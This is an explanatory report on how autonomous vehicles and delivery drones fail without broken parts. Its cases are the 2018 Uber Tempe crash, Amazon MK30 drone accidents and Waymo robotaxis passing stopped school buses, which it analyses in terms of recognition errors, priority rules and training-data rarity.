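# How goal-pursuing autonomous systems fail in ordinary operation, and what training distributions have to do with it

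## Goals, ordinary conditions and training data

Driverless taxis, delivery drones and the computers that run traffic lights are autonomous systems that pursue goals. Each senses its surroundings and chooses actions that serve a goal its builders set, without a person directing every step. Such systems sometimes cause harm even when every part works, nobody has tampered with them and they are doing the job they were built to do. The cause may be the goal, the system's picture of its surroundings, or the examples it learned from. An early and unusually well-documented case is a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

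### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added an automated driving system. Because the system was in development, a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

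The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The system tracked her from then until the crash but assigned her a series of wrong categories.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not on the car's path |
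| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and travelling along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
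| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; alarm sounds, plan for gradual slowing |

The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and the typical goal of its category (a vehicle in a lane usually continues along that lane). Whenever the category changed, the software dropped the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects in the category "other" and treated them as standing still. Herzberg was crossing the lanes the whole time, but each time the software relabelled her, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions.

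The design also did not account for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk, and the software did not assign such pedestrians the goal of crossing. It could still have used the woman's measured speed to project her path across the road if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

By 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, the system had correctly determined that an object was in its path, and another design feature took effect. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the system detected an emergency, it held back from braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver stepped in. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After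 that second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether, not if it would merely reduce the impact. Even without this delay, the car could not have reached full permitted braking before impact, because the permitted rate of build-up meant that would take 1.4 seconds.

Uber had removed or neglected several other safeguards that might have caught the error. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with the emergency braking on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two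 people to one about five months before the crash. The remaining safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its drivers, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Prosecutors first charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her distraction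 broke company rules, but it was predictable because people are poor at watching automation for failures. The NTSB cited research that they get worse at it as failures become rarer.

Uber changed the design before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block, kept an object's history when its category changed, and no longer delayed emergency braking. When Uber replayed the crash in simulation, the new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than four seconds before it and avoided the collision. The faults of a 2018 prototype do not show how today's driverless fleets perform, but these cars still encounter pedestrians crossing mid-block. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, a list last updated in April 2026, includes an open inquiry into a Waymo car that struck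 a nine-year-old crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica in January 2026. It is not known whether the two crashes share any cause.

### A failure without a fault

In this report, ordinary operation means using a system for its intended purpose, in conditions it can be expected to meet, with no attack and no broken part. Investigators of the Tempe crash found no defect in the Volvo's brakes, lights, suspension or tyres, and the automated driving system logged no sensor or system failure. Uber's fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The crash fits the definition, except that the intended use included a human watching the road.

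A related term is the operational design domain, which is the set of places, weather, roads and times in which a system is approved to run. Uber allowed its cars to drive themselves in Tempe only on routes it had mapped beforehand, at up to 45 mph, off the highways, and not in heavy rain or snow. It did not restrict driving in the dark. The crash happened within all of these limits. Such a domain describes the setting but doesn't specify what other people will do in it, so "mapped city streets, dry, at night" includes cases where someone steps off the median.

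What the system does inside its domain depends on its objective and its policy. The objective is the quantity or set of priorities that a system is built or trained to pursue; for a test car it covers at least finishing the route, avoiding collisions and driving smoothly. The policy is the rule, learned or written, that turns what the system perceives into what it does. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, follows a common convention in robotics and writes a policy as a mapping from observations and a goal to actions:

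action = π(observations so far, goal)

The policy is written π. In Tempe, the one-second delay was part of the policy. Uber's engineers adopted it as a means to an objective that included not braking for obstacles that weren't there.

Engineers call a hazard a functional insufficiency when it comes from the limits of a working design rather than from a faulty part. The term comes from an international standard for road vehicles, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers both gaps in the specification and shortfalls in the system's performance. The Tempe crash involved both, because the specification left out pedestrians crossing mid-block and the perception software could not consistently classify a woman with a bicycle.

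The record does not show that Uber trained its software on too few such scenes. NTSB investigators noted that automated driving relies on machine learning, but they did not attribute the crash to training data. Several of the decisive features, including the missing goal and the suppressed braking, appear in their account as design choices.

### Recognition, priorities and goals

Harm in ordinary operation can start in three different places, and the remedies differ.

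When a system fails to recognise its situation, it does something that would be sensible in a different one. The phrase "silent failure", as Or uses it, refers to cases in which a system carries on with apparent confidence while its model of the world is wrong, so nothing crashes or reports an error. In Tempe, until 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's system planned on the assumption that the object ahead would stay out of the car's path, either because it was standing still or because it was travelling along the next lane. Under that assumption, there was no reason for the car to slow down.

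A system may also recognise the situation well enough but rank its priorities wrongly. For example, a car may have to choose between braking and waiting. Let p be the probability that a hazard is real, H the harm of not braking for a real hazard, and F the harm of braking hard for a false one. Braking is the better choice when p × H is larger than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is larger than F / (F + H). If designers count hitting a person as 1,000 times worse than a needless emergency stop, the car should brake at any probability above roughly 0.1%. If they count it as only 10 times worse, the threshold rises to about 9%, and the car will wait when it should brake for many real hazards. Uber's delay was a cruder rule because it applied to every emergency, and it was defensible only if designers could assume that an alert human would intervene.

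A system may also fail because it has the wrong goal. Designers can cause this directly through reward misspecification, which means training the system on a measurable stand-in that differs from what they wanted. Even with a correct reward, a system can learn to pursue something else that coincided with it in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and have produced it in game-playing agents. Making a system with the wrong goal more capable doesn't help, because it then reaches that goal more reliably. Nothing in the Tempe record points to a wrong goal.

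One way to tell these sources apart is to ask whether the system would have acted well if its picture of the scene had been correct. For Tempe, Uber's later simulation provides something close to an answer. In it, the software recognised the pedestrian early and began to brake with more than four seconds left, so the rules for last-second emergencies would hardly have mattered. The main technical failure was in recognition and the path prediction that depended on it. The system's ranking of priorities then used up the little time that remained.

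Errors of recognition often look like errors of judgement from the outside. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount the case of a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The perception software had misread the situation, so the planning software pulled the car over, a reasonable response to many incidents, when it should have kept the car where it was. A bystander could not have told whether the car had misperceived the scene or had put clearing the lane ahead of the person's safety. Investigators need the car's internal records to distinguish the two.

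### How a policy learns, and from what

Engineers can write a policy by hand as a set of rules, or they can train one. Training starts with a mathematical function that has many adjustable values, called parameters. A program runs examples through the function, measures the error in its output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many times. Training methods differ in how they measure error. In imitation learning, the policy copies a human or other expert, and the error is the distance between its action and the expert's. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a numerical reward stands in for success. Perception software typically learns from images in which people have marked the pedestrians and bicycles.

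Driving systems also differ in how much of the task a single learned function covers. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, contrasts traditional modular systems, which separate perception, prediction and planning, with end-to-end systems, which map raw sensor data directly to driving actions. Modular systems are easier to interpret and debug. Uber's system kept a category and a predicted path for every object, so investigators could draw up a timeline of the crash. An end-to-end system need not form such categories, so investigators of a similar crash could have much less interpretable data.

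Under either design, training usually minimises an average:

average error = sum over all situations of (share of the examples × error in that situation)

A system's training distribution is the range of situations it was trained on and how often each occurred. It depends on where, when and how engineers collected the data, and it can differ a good deal from conditions on the street. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) illustrates this. It ranked the types of scene in nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving recordings, by frequency and classed everything beyond the most common 80% as "long-tail", meaning rare. Night driving counted as rare because 88% of the scenes took place by day. That rarity is a property of the recordings, since every city has a night every day.

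Some conditions are also rare on the road. Xu and colleagues searched 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs for difficult scenes, such as construction zones, debris and complicated encounters with pedestrians or cyclists. Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. The exact figure depends on the filters, but with a proportion this small, a policy trained on unsorted driving would learn little about difficult scenes.

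Training to minimize the average error makes this worse, because a small improvement on ordinary examples can lower the average more than fixing a large error on rare ones. Suppose a rare condition supplies 100 of a million training examples, and the error is the distance in metres between the policy's path and the expert's. The policy is off by half a metre on ordinary examples and by 25 metres in the rare condition, which would be disastrous on a road. Eliminating the error in the rare condition would lower the average by 0.0025 metres, while a 1% improvement on the ordinary examples would lower it by 0.005 metres.

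### A million trips

The same arithmetic applies after the system goes into service. Suppose a fleet makes a million trips. It meets a rare condition on 100 of them and fails on 20% of those. On the other trips, it fails once in a million.

| | Trips | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare condition | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Everything else | 999,900 | 1 in a million | about 1 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 21 in a million | about 21 |

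The fleet completes 99.998% of its trips without failure. About 20 of its 21 failures happen in a rare condition that occurs on one trip in ten thousand. Halving the failure rate in that condition would prevent about ten failures, whereas making the system ten times more reliable in ordinary conditions would prevent about one.

A test programme can easily miss this. In 10,000 test trips, the fleet would meet the rare condition once on average, and it would have about an 81% chance of completing every trip without a failure. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. Another vehicle had struck the Uber car in 33 of them, and none involved an Uber car hitting a pedestrian. But there is no record of how often the cars had met people crossing mid-block and coped, so nobody can work out their failure rate in that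 situation.

Tests on deliberately hard driving scenes can give failure rates higher than 20%. *OpenLongTail* (2026), a study of how to generate more data on rare driving events, tested two recent learned driving models in simulations of such events. On average, Alpamayo R1 collided in 58.8% of events and Alpamayo 1.5 in 61.1%. In events involving cyclists, Alpamayo R1 collided 50% of the time and Alpamayo 1.5 collided every time, but Alpamayo 1.5 did better than R1 around uncommon vehicles. These results show that a model's competence can vary widely from one condition to another. They do not give a crash rate for real streets, because the events were simulated and chosen for their difficulty, and round figures such as 50% and 100% suggest that there were few events in each category.

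The expected number of failures also depends on where the fleet drives. If the invented fleet moved to a city where the rare condition occurs on 1,000 trips in a million instead of 100, expected failures would rise from 21 to about 201, even though the software would be just as reliable in each condition. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets in use. In another form, the new city presents a situation that never appeared in training, and there may be no known failure rate to multiply by the number of trips.

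An obvious remedy is to train the policy on rare conditions more often than they occur, by collecting them, simulating them or giving them extra weight in the average. But a policy trained on data where hazards are far more common than on the road tends to predict hazards that aren't there and brake unnecessarily, which is the problem Uber's one-second delay was meant to solve. The remedy also works only for conditions that someone has thought of and then accounted for in the software. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its safety drivers for jaywalkers, but its cars' software had no crossing goal to assign to jaywalkers.

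## Amazon's delivery drones

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises on fixed wings and drops a package of up to five pounds from about 13 feet above the customer's yard. It weighs about 83 pounds fully loaded and flies at up to 67 mph, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It takes off, flies and lands without a pilot steering it. The MK30 began carrying customers' orders in November 2024. In the accidents that followed in Oregon, Arizona and Michigan, the drones were on routine or practice flights when they missed or misjudged something about their surroundings.

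### Motors cut at 217 feet

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new software at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. Shortly before 10 a.m., an MK30 dropped a package at a mock house and flew back to its landing pad. While still 217 feet up, it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) carries Bloomberg's account of the cause, which its reporters pieced together from NTSB documents and interviews.

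Both drones were trying to land, and a drone that has landed should stop its propellers. The error lay in the signal that triggered the shutdown. The MK30 used lidar to estimate its height, by timing how long a pulse of light takes to reach the ground and return:

height = speed of light × return time / 2

A software update had made the drones' lidar more sensitive and therefore more prone to false readings from rain, according to DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025). A lidar pulse takes about 0.44 millionths of a second to reach the ground from 217 feet and return. If something just below the sensor reflects the pulse instead, it returns about 200 times sooner and the drone appears to be on the ground. The software treated those false readings as proof that the drone had landed.

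It is unclear whether it was raining. Bloomberg described both drones as flying through light rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. In the probable cause that appears in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, the NTSB attributed one of the crashes to "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and did not mention rain. All the accounts agree on the update and the false altitude. If the air was dry, something else triggered the bad readings, and the probable cause does not identify it.

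The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had a second way of detecting a landing. Two metal prongs, or squat switches, stuck out from its underside, and the ground pushed them in when the drone touched down. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the MK27 treated itself as landed only if at least two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Suppose the lidar falsely indicates a landing on one flight in 1,000 and each switch does so on one flight in 10,000, independently of one another. A drone that relies on the lidar alone will then shut down in the air on one flight in 1,000. With the two-out-of-three vote, the chance is at most

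2 × (1/1,000 × 1/10,000) + (1/10,000 × 1/10,000) ≈ 1 in 5 million

The figures are invented, but the gain is large because rain that causes a false lidar reading cannot also press a switch. A second lidar would have added much less, since whatever causes a false reading in one is likely to do the same in the other.

Amazon's engineers left the squat switches off the MK30. Bloomberg could not establish why, though it noted that engineers often remove parts they consider redundant to save cost and weight. One source suggested the reason may have been that Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' yards, whereas the MK30 drops its packages from the air. Squat switches detect contact directly, but the MK30's software infers it when lidar measures a distance close to zero, and that inference can be wrong if something other than the ground produces a short reading.

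Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting "misleading". Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. Her objection is reasonable, since nobody has repeated the flights with switches fitted, and switches can stick. But if the source described the old vote correctly, a false lidar reading could not have stopped the motors by itself. Amazon's fix also added independent evidence. Kudrna said the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and now combined several sensor inputs so that one errant lidar reading could not cause an accident. The FAA approved the changes on 12 March 2025.

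Rain and dust were both suspected causes. Amazon had paused its commercial deliveries in January 2025 because it found that dust around its Phoenix-area base could distort the altitude data, in what it described as extremely rare cases. Another company's aircraft had already crashed after a false landing signal. In June 2019, an uncrewed prototype from Aurora Flight Sciences was landing at an airport in Manassas, Virginia, when strong vibration activated its ground-sensing system. NTSB investigators found that the autopilot then switched to its "ground" mode and slowed the rotors, and the aircraft lost the lift it needed to hover.

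The Oregon crashes fit the definition of ordinary operation less well than the others. No source reports a broken sensor, but the update introduced an error, so the failure resembles a conventional software defect. Amazon was also testing at a closed range, partly to find such defects. Investigators did not connect the crashes with training data, and no source suggests that a learned model produced the altitude reading.

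### A crane on the route

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s making commercial flights from Amazon's delivery centre in Tolleson, Arizona, struck the same mobile crane about 1.25 miles away. The crane was there for roof work on a business, according to DroneXL (2025). Nobody was hurt, but the batteries of both drones caught fire. The NTSB's factual reports, available through the independent search site NTSB Reports (2025), give this sequence:

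| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's crews scan the area and find no obstructions |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop at a height of about 200 feet, some 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves |
| 09:58:04 | It starts to drop from about 200 feet |
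| 09:58:08 | Contact ends at about 60 feet, some 160 feet east of the crane |

Amazon had ground surveillance crews scan the rooftops around the delivery centre for new obstacles twice a day, in the morning and about midday. The morning scan took place at least half an hour before the crane was raised. When the first drone hit the crane, the next scan was still about two hours away, and Amazon's information about the route was almost three hours old.

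Two scans a day leave long gaps. Suppose crews scan at 07:00 and 12:00, and workers raise a crane at a random moment in between. If the crane stays up, it will stand undetected for two and a half hours on average. If workers lower it after two hours, there is a 60% chance that neither scan will detect it. Hourly scans would shorten the average wait to 30 minutes, still long enough for two drones flying nine minutes apart to hit the same crane.

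The second collision should have been easier to prevent than the first, because the second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first one's data had stopped. A rule that held all departures along a route whenever a drone on it stopped sending data would have kept the second drone on the ground, without requiring it to recognise a crane. The NTSB's narrative does not mention such a rule or indicate whether anyone at Amazon had noticed that the first drone was missing.

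The reported heights conflict. The crane operator estimated that the crane reached about 197 feet and that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet. But the first drone's flight data put it at about 200 feet, its planned height, just before the collision. At that height it would have cleared the crane by about three feet. Either the operator's estimates were wrong or the drones were 35 to 50 feet lower than their data indicated, and the factual reports on NTSB Reports do not establish which. If the drones were lower than planned, they had a problem with altitude as well as with avoiding the crane.

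An Amazon spokesperson told CNN that the company had completed its own internal review and was confident there "wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them", as Niles reports in *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*. Amazon nevertheless introduced what it called "enhanced visual landscape inspections" to look for moving obstructions such as cranes, but did not specify in its statement how often crews would carry them out. The company paused its Arizona deliveries the day after the crashes and planned to resume them a day later, according to Shepardson (2025), in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*.

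The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, drew a different conclusion. It told the FAA that two drones hitting the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem, FLYING reported. Both sides could be right if Amazon relied on its ground crews to find cranes. In that case, every component of the drones could have worked as designed, and any other MK30 on that path at that height would also have hit the crane. That would be a functional insufficiency in the delivery operation, including the scans. The NTSB's factual reports do not give a probable cause.

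They do not mention training data either. A learned obstacle detector could have missed the crane because its training data included too few cranes, or the MK30 may have had no detector for cranes at cruising height. More varied training data would help only in the first case.

### What the MK30 can detect

Public descriptions of the drone give some idea of which is more likely. In a draft environmental assessment, the FAA states that the MK30 has collision avoidance technology "to help avoid conflicts with other aircraft and drones during flight", a description that does not cover cranes. The FAA expects outbound flights to be at heights of 180 to 279 feet. The Tolleson crane could extend to about 300 feet, so a crane of that type can block the entire height range. These details make the ground crews' scans look like an important part of the design, though they do not prove that the MK30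 cannot detect cranes.

Amazon says its MK30 drone can make a "safe contingent landing" if it meets unexpected weather, an obstacle or other air traffic, or if several of its systems fail. The drone switches from forward to vertical flight and uses its onboard perception system to look for a clear place to land. According to FLYING, Amazon refines this procedure by simulating failures in tests, with complications such as fog and blocked landing areas.

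The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes one of those tests, which went wrong on 21 February 2025. Amazon was testing how an MK30 would respond to a hazard as it climbed away from a delivery. Staff put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but it struck the cart. After coming to rest beside the cart, it made an unplanned vertical climb, began to oscillate and crashed. Amazon reported no mechanical failure before the accident. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle.

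The MK30 may have failed to recognise the cart, or it may have recognised it but prioritised avoiding the drone overhead. The NTSB did not determine which. The accident shows that the MK30 could detect an object above it, at least when that object was another drone.

### Cables above the yard

Nine months later, on 18 November 2025, a drone in commercial service had trouble in the same phase of flight. The MK30 had just delivered a package in Waco, Texas, where Amazon had launched its service 13 days earlier. As it rose from the customer's yard, one of its propellers caught and cut an overhead internet cable, according to DroneXL (2025). The motors then shut down and the drone came down largely intact. Amazon called this a safe contingent landing and said the drone had "clipped a thin, overhead internet cable" (FOX Business, *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet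 cable*). Nobody was hurt. The FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB declined to because it classed the event as too minor.

*Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) describes a similar accident a year later that ended worse. On 20 November 2026, Jim Brennan's wife ordered shampoo from Amazon to their home in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. The couple expected a truck, but were notified that a drone would arrive in seven minutes. Brennan told a local television station that the drone dropped the shampoo in the back yard, started to climb, and hit a fibre-optic cable that knocked off one of its propellers. "Like a sick bird, it tried to go up," he said. The drone came down on a neighbour's garage and became tangled in power lines.

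Other reports differ on the order of events. Newsradio WOOD 1300's *Amazon Delivery Drone Crashes Onto Michigan Garage After Snagging Wire* (2026) reports that the drone hit the fibre-optic cable first, then a power line and then the roof, whereas Daleo (2026), in *Amazon Drone Damages Michigan Resident’s Garage*, mentions it hitting only a power line before it lost control. The garage had minor damage, and nobody was injured. The power company briefly cut electricity to a nearby home so that crews could remove the drone, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*.

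The FAA is investigating the collision. The NTSB said in comments Gizmodo published on 25 November that it had not yet decided whether to investigate, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* lists both agencies as investigating. Neither has published a cause. According to Brennan, the collision caused the propeller to come off, and no source reports an earlier fault.

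In both Waco and Huntington Woods, the drone came down to the yard without hitting anything, then struck a cable on its way up. It may have taken a slightly different path up, or wind may have moved the drone or the cable. Its sensors may also have had a better view downwards than upwards. Investigators have not said which explanation, if any, is correct.

Cables are also hard for cameras to see. A cable one centimetre thick and ten metres away spans about 0.06 degrees of a camera's view. If the camera spreads a 90-degree view over 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers 0.09 degrees, so the cable is narrower than a pixel. It may appear as a faint line or vanish into the background. The MK30's cameras may be much sharper than this hypothetical one, but the example shows how a drone could detect another drone overhead and miss a cable at the same distance.

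More training images of cables might help if the drone's cameras can resolve cables and a learned model recognises them. Neither condition is established for the MK30, and no source attributes the Waco or Huntington Woods accident to training data or reports a general change to how the drone detects cables. The only recorded change after the Huntington Woods accident is that Brennan's house went on a no-drone list, which protects only that yard.

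### How often the drones crash

Amazon's spokesperson told Gil that incidents are "extremely rare". The company reports nearly 6,000 flights a day and hundreds of thousands of packages delivered so far in 2026. Gil's article mentions two crashes that year, the one in Huntington Woods and another in February, when a drone hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. It gives no cause for the Richardson crash.

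If "hundreds of thousands" means between 200,000 and 900,000 deliveries, two crashes amount to roughly one for every 100,000 to 450,000 deliveries. At 6,000 flights a day, with one delivery per flight, that would mean a crash every 17 to 75 days. Because the estimate is based on only two crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth of the observed rate to three and a half times that rate. The count may also be too low, because it includes only crashes that one article listed.

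Amazon aims for its drones to deliver 500 million packages a year by 2030. If the crash rate stayed at one per 100,000 to 450,000 deliveries, there would be about 1,100 to 5,000 crashes a year, involving aircraft that weigh about 80 pounds.

A similar rate can't be calculated for 2025, the year of the Tolleson and Waco accidents. As of November 2025, Amazon had not updated its delivery total since passing 100 deliveries in 2023, according to FLYING.

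As with the invented fleet's million trips, an overall rate doesn't show the conditions in which the drones fail. The Tolleson record covers two flights that encountered the raised crane, and both hit it. Other drones may have passed it safely earlier that morning, but the NTSB's narrative does not mention any. For cables, the useful figure would be crashes per delivery to yards with overhead lines, which Amazon has not released. This figure matters because Amazon announced in August 2026 that it would expand to nearly 500 US cities and towns by the end of the year, and overhead lines may be more common in some of them.

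## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. On a two-lane road without a median, every state requires traffic in both directions to stop (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). From August 2025, cameras on buses in Austin, Texas, repeatedly recorded driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo driving past while these signals were on. Many of the taxis did respond to the bus but drove on too early, whereas Amazon's drones may never have detected the crane and cables they hit.

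### Atlanta and Austin

The problem became widely known through a video filmed in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports about it. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car, with no safety driver on board, approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street and halted. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove down the road past the extended stop arm.

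According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. This account may explain why the car set off, but the car then drove along the whole left side of the bus, where the stop arm was out. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

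Austin's school district had more systematic evidence. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that all 519 of the district's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. A contractor's staff check the footage, and the district's police decide whether to ticket the vehicle's owner. By late October the district had counted 12 violations by Waymo cars, and on 29 October its lawyer asked the company to pay its fines and fix the problem. By 14 November the count had reached 19.

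In the videos, some cars did not stop at all. Others passed the first of the bus's two stop arms, halted abruptly alongside the bus and then passed the second. Some stopped for a few seconds before going around. On 14 November, a car waited while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerated before the student was off the road.

### Why a stopped car drove on

Waymo explained the cause on 10 December in a filing to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The feature was not new, but it began to cause trouble with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The failure then unfolded in this order:

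1. The car met a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stopped or began to stop.
2. The new prediction method led the software to calculate that the car might be in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The feature for priority vehicles took effect, and the car moved off to get out of the way.
4. The bus still had its signals on, so the car passed it illegally.

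Waymo did not say what the new method predicted about the buses. The software may have predicted that a bus would pull away sooner than it would, in which case a car waiting near the bus's path would appear to be blocking the bus.

A robotaxi should wait for children to cross, and it should not block a bus that is trying to leave. These two objectives seldom conflicted at a stopped school bus as long as the software rarely calculated that a waiting car was in the way, so it mattered little which took priority. The August release made the conflict common enough to notice.

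As with the Tempe crash, we can ask whether the car would have acted well if its picture of the scene had been correct. It probably would have, because a bus with its stop arm out is not about to leave, so the car would have had no reason to move. But the car's priorities were also in the wrong order. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a bus goes nowhere until it has closed its door and turned off its signals, so even a car that is blocking one can wait. Waymo's remedy changed the order so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying put for a bus with active signals. This protects against wrong predictions in general, including any that a later release might introduce.

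Such conflicts are difficult to find by testing features separately. The feature for priority vehicles had not changed, and the new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average, but the two failed in combination. A system with 50 features has 1,225 possible pairs, and a pair may conflict only in particular surroundings, such as beside a stopped school bus.

Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect. No part had broken, however, and the company said the sensors that detect pedestrians stayed fully functional while cars drove past the buses. The case is therefore a functional insufficiency, and it happened in conditions that occur in a city twice every school day. Waymo did not mention training data in the filing or say whether the new prediction method was learned from data.

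### Violations outside the explanation

Waymo attributed only 12 citations to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin district counted 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, seven violations there remain unexplained. In Atlanta, a school spokesperson told Blad that the district had recorded nine violations since May 2025, so the problem there seems to have begun before the August release.

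Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, objects that Waymo's explanation does not match many of the videos. The explanation concerns cars that were "stopped or stopping", but in a number of the videos the car did not visibly stop or even slow down. A car that goes past at a steady speed may not have recognised the bus or its signals, and that error would need a different remedy.

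He also suggests, as an acknowledged guess, that Waymo had switched to end-to-end machine learning and that this made unusual cases harder to correct. Waymo's filing describes a prediction method and a separate feature for priority vehicles, which sounds more like a modular system, but a short legal document is weak evidence about how the software is built.

It also matters whether the failures were old or new. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that either answer is uncomfortable for Waymo. If the cars had always done this, Waymo had missed the problem or left it unfixed, and if they had only just started, the miles already driven were poor evidence about the current software. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that caused the recall. The record suggests that both are partly true, since the recalled behaviour was new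 but some violations appear to be older.

### The November update

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped school buses. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The same update made other changes to how the cars behaved around school buses.

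On 5 November, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD that it had updated its software. The district replied on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had happened after that letter and that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

The second part of that complaint is better supported than the first. All five violations happened by 14 November, three days before the last cars received the update. Nobody has published which version each car was running, so some or all of them may have been using the old software.

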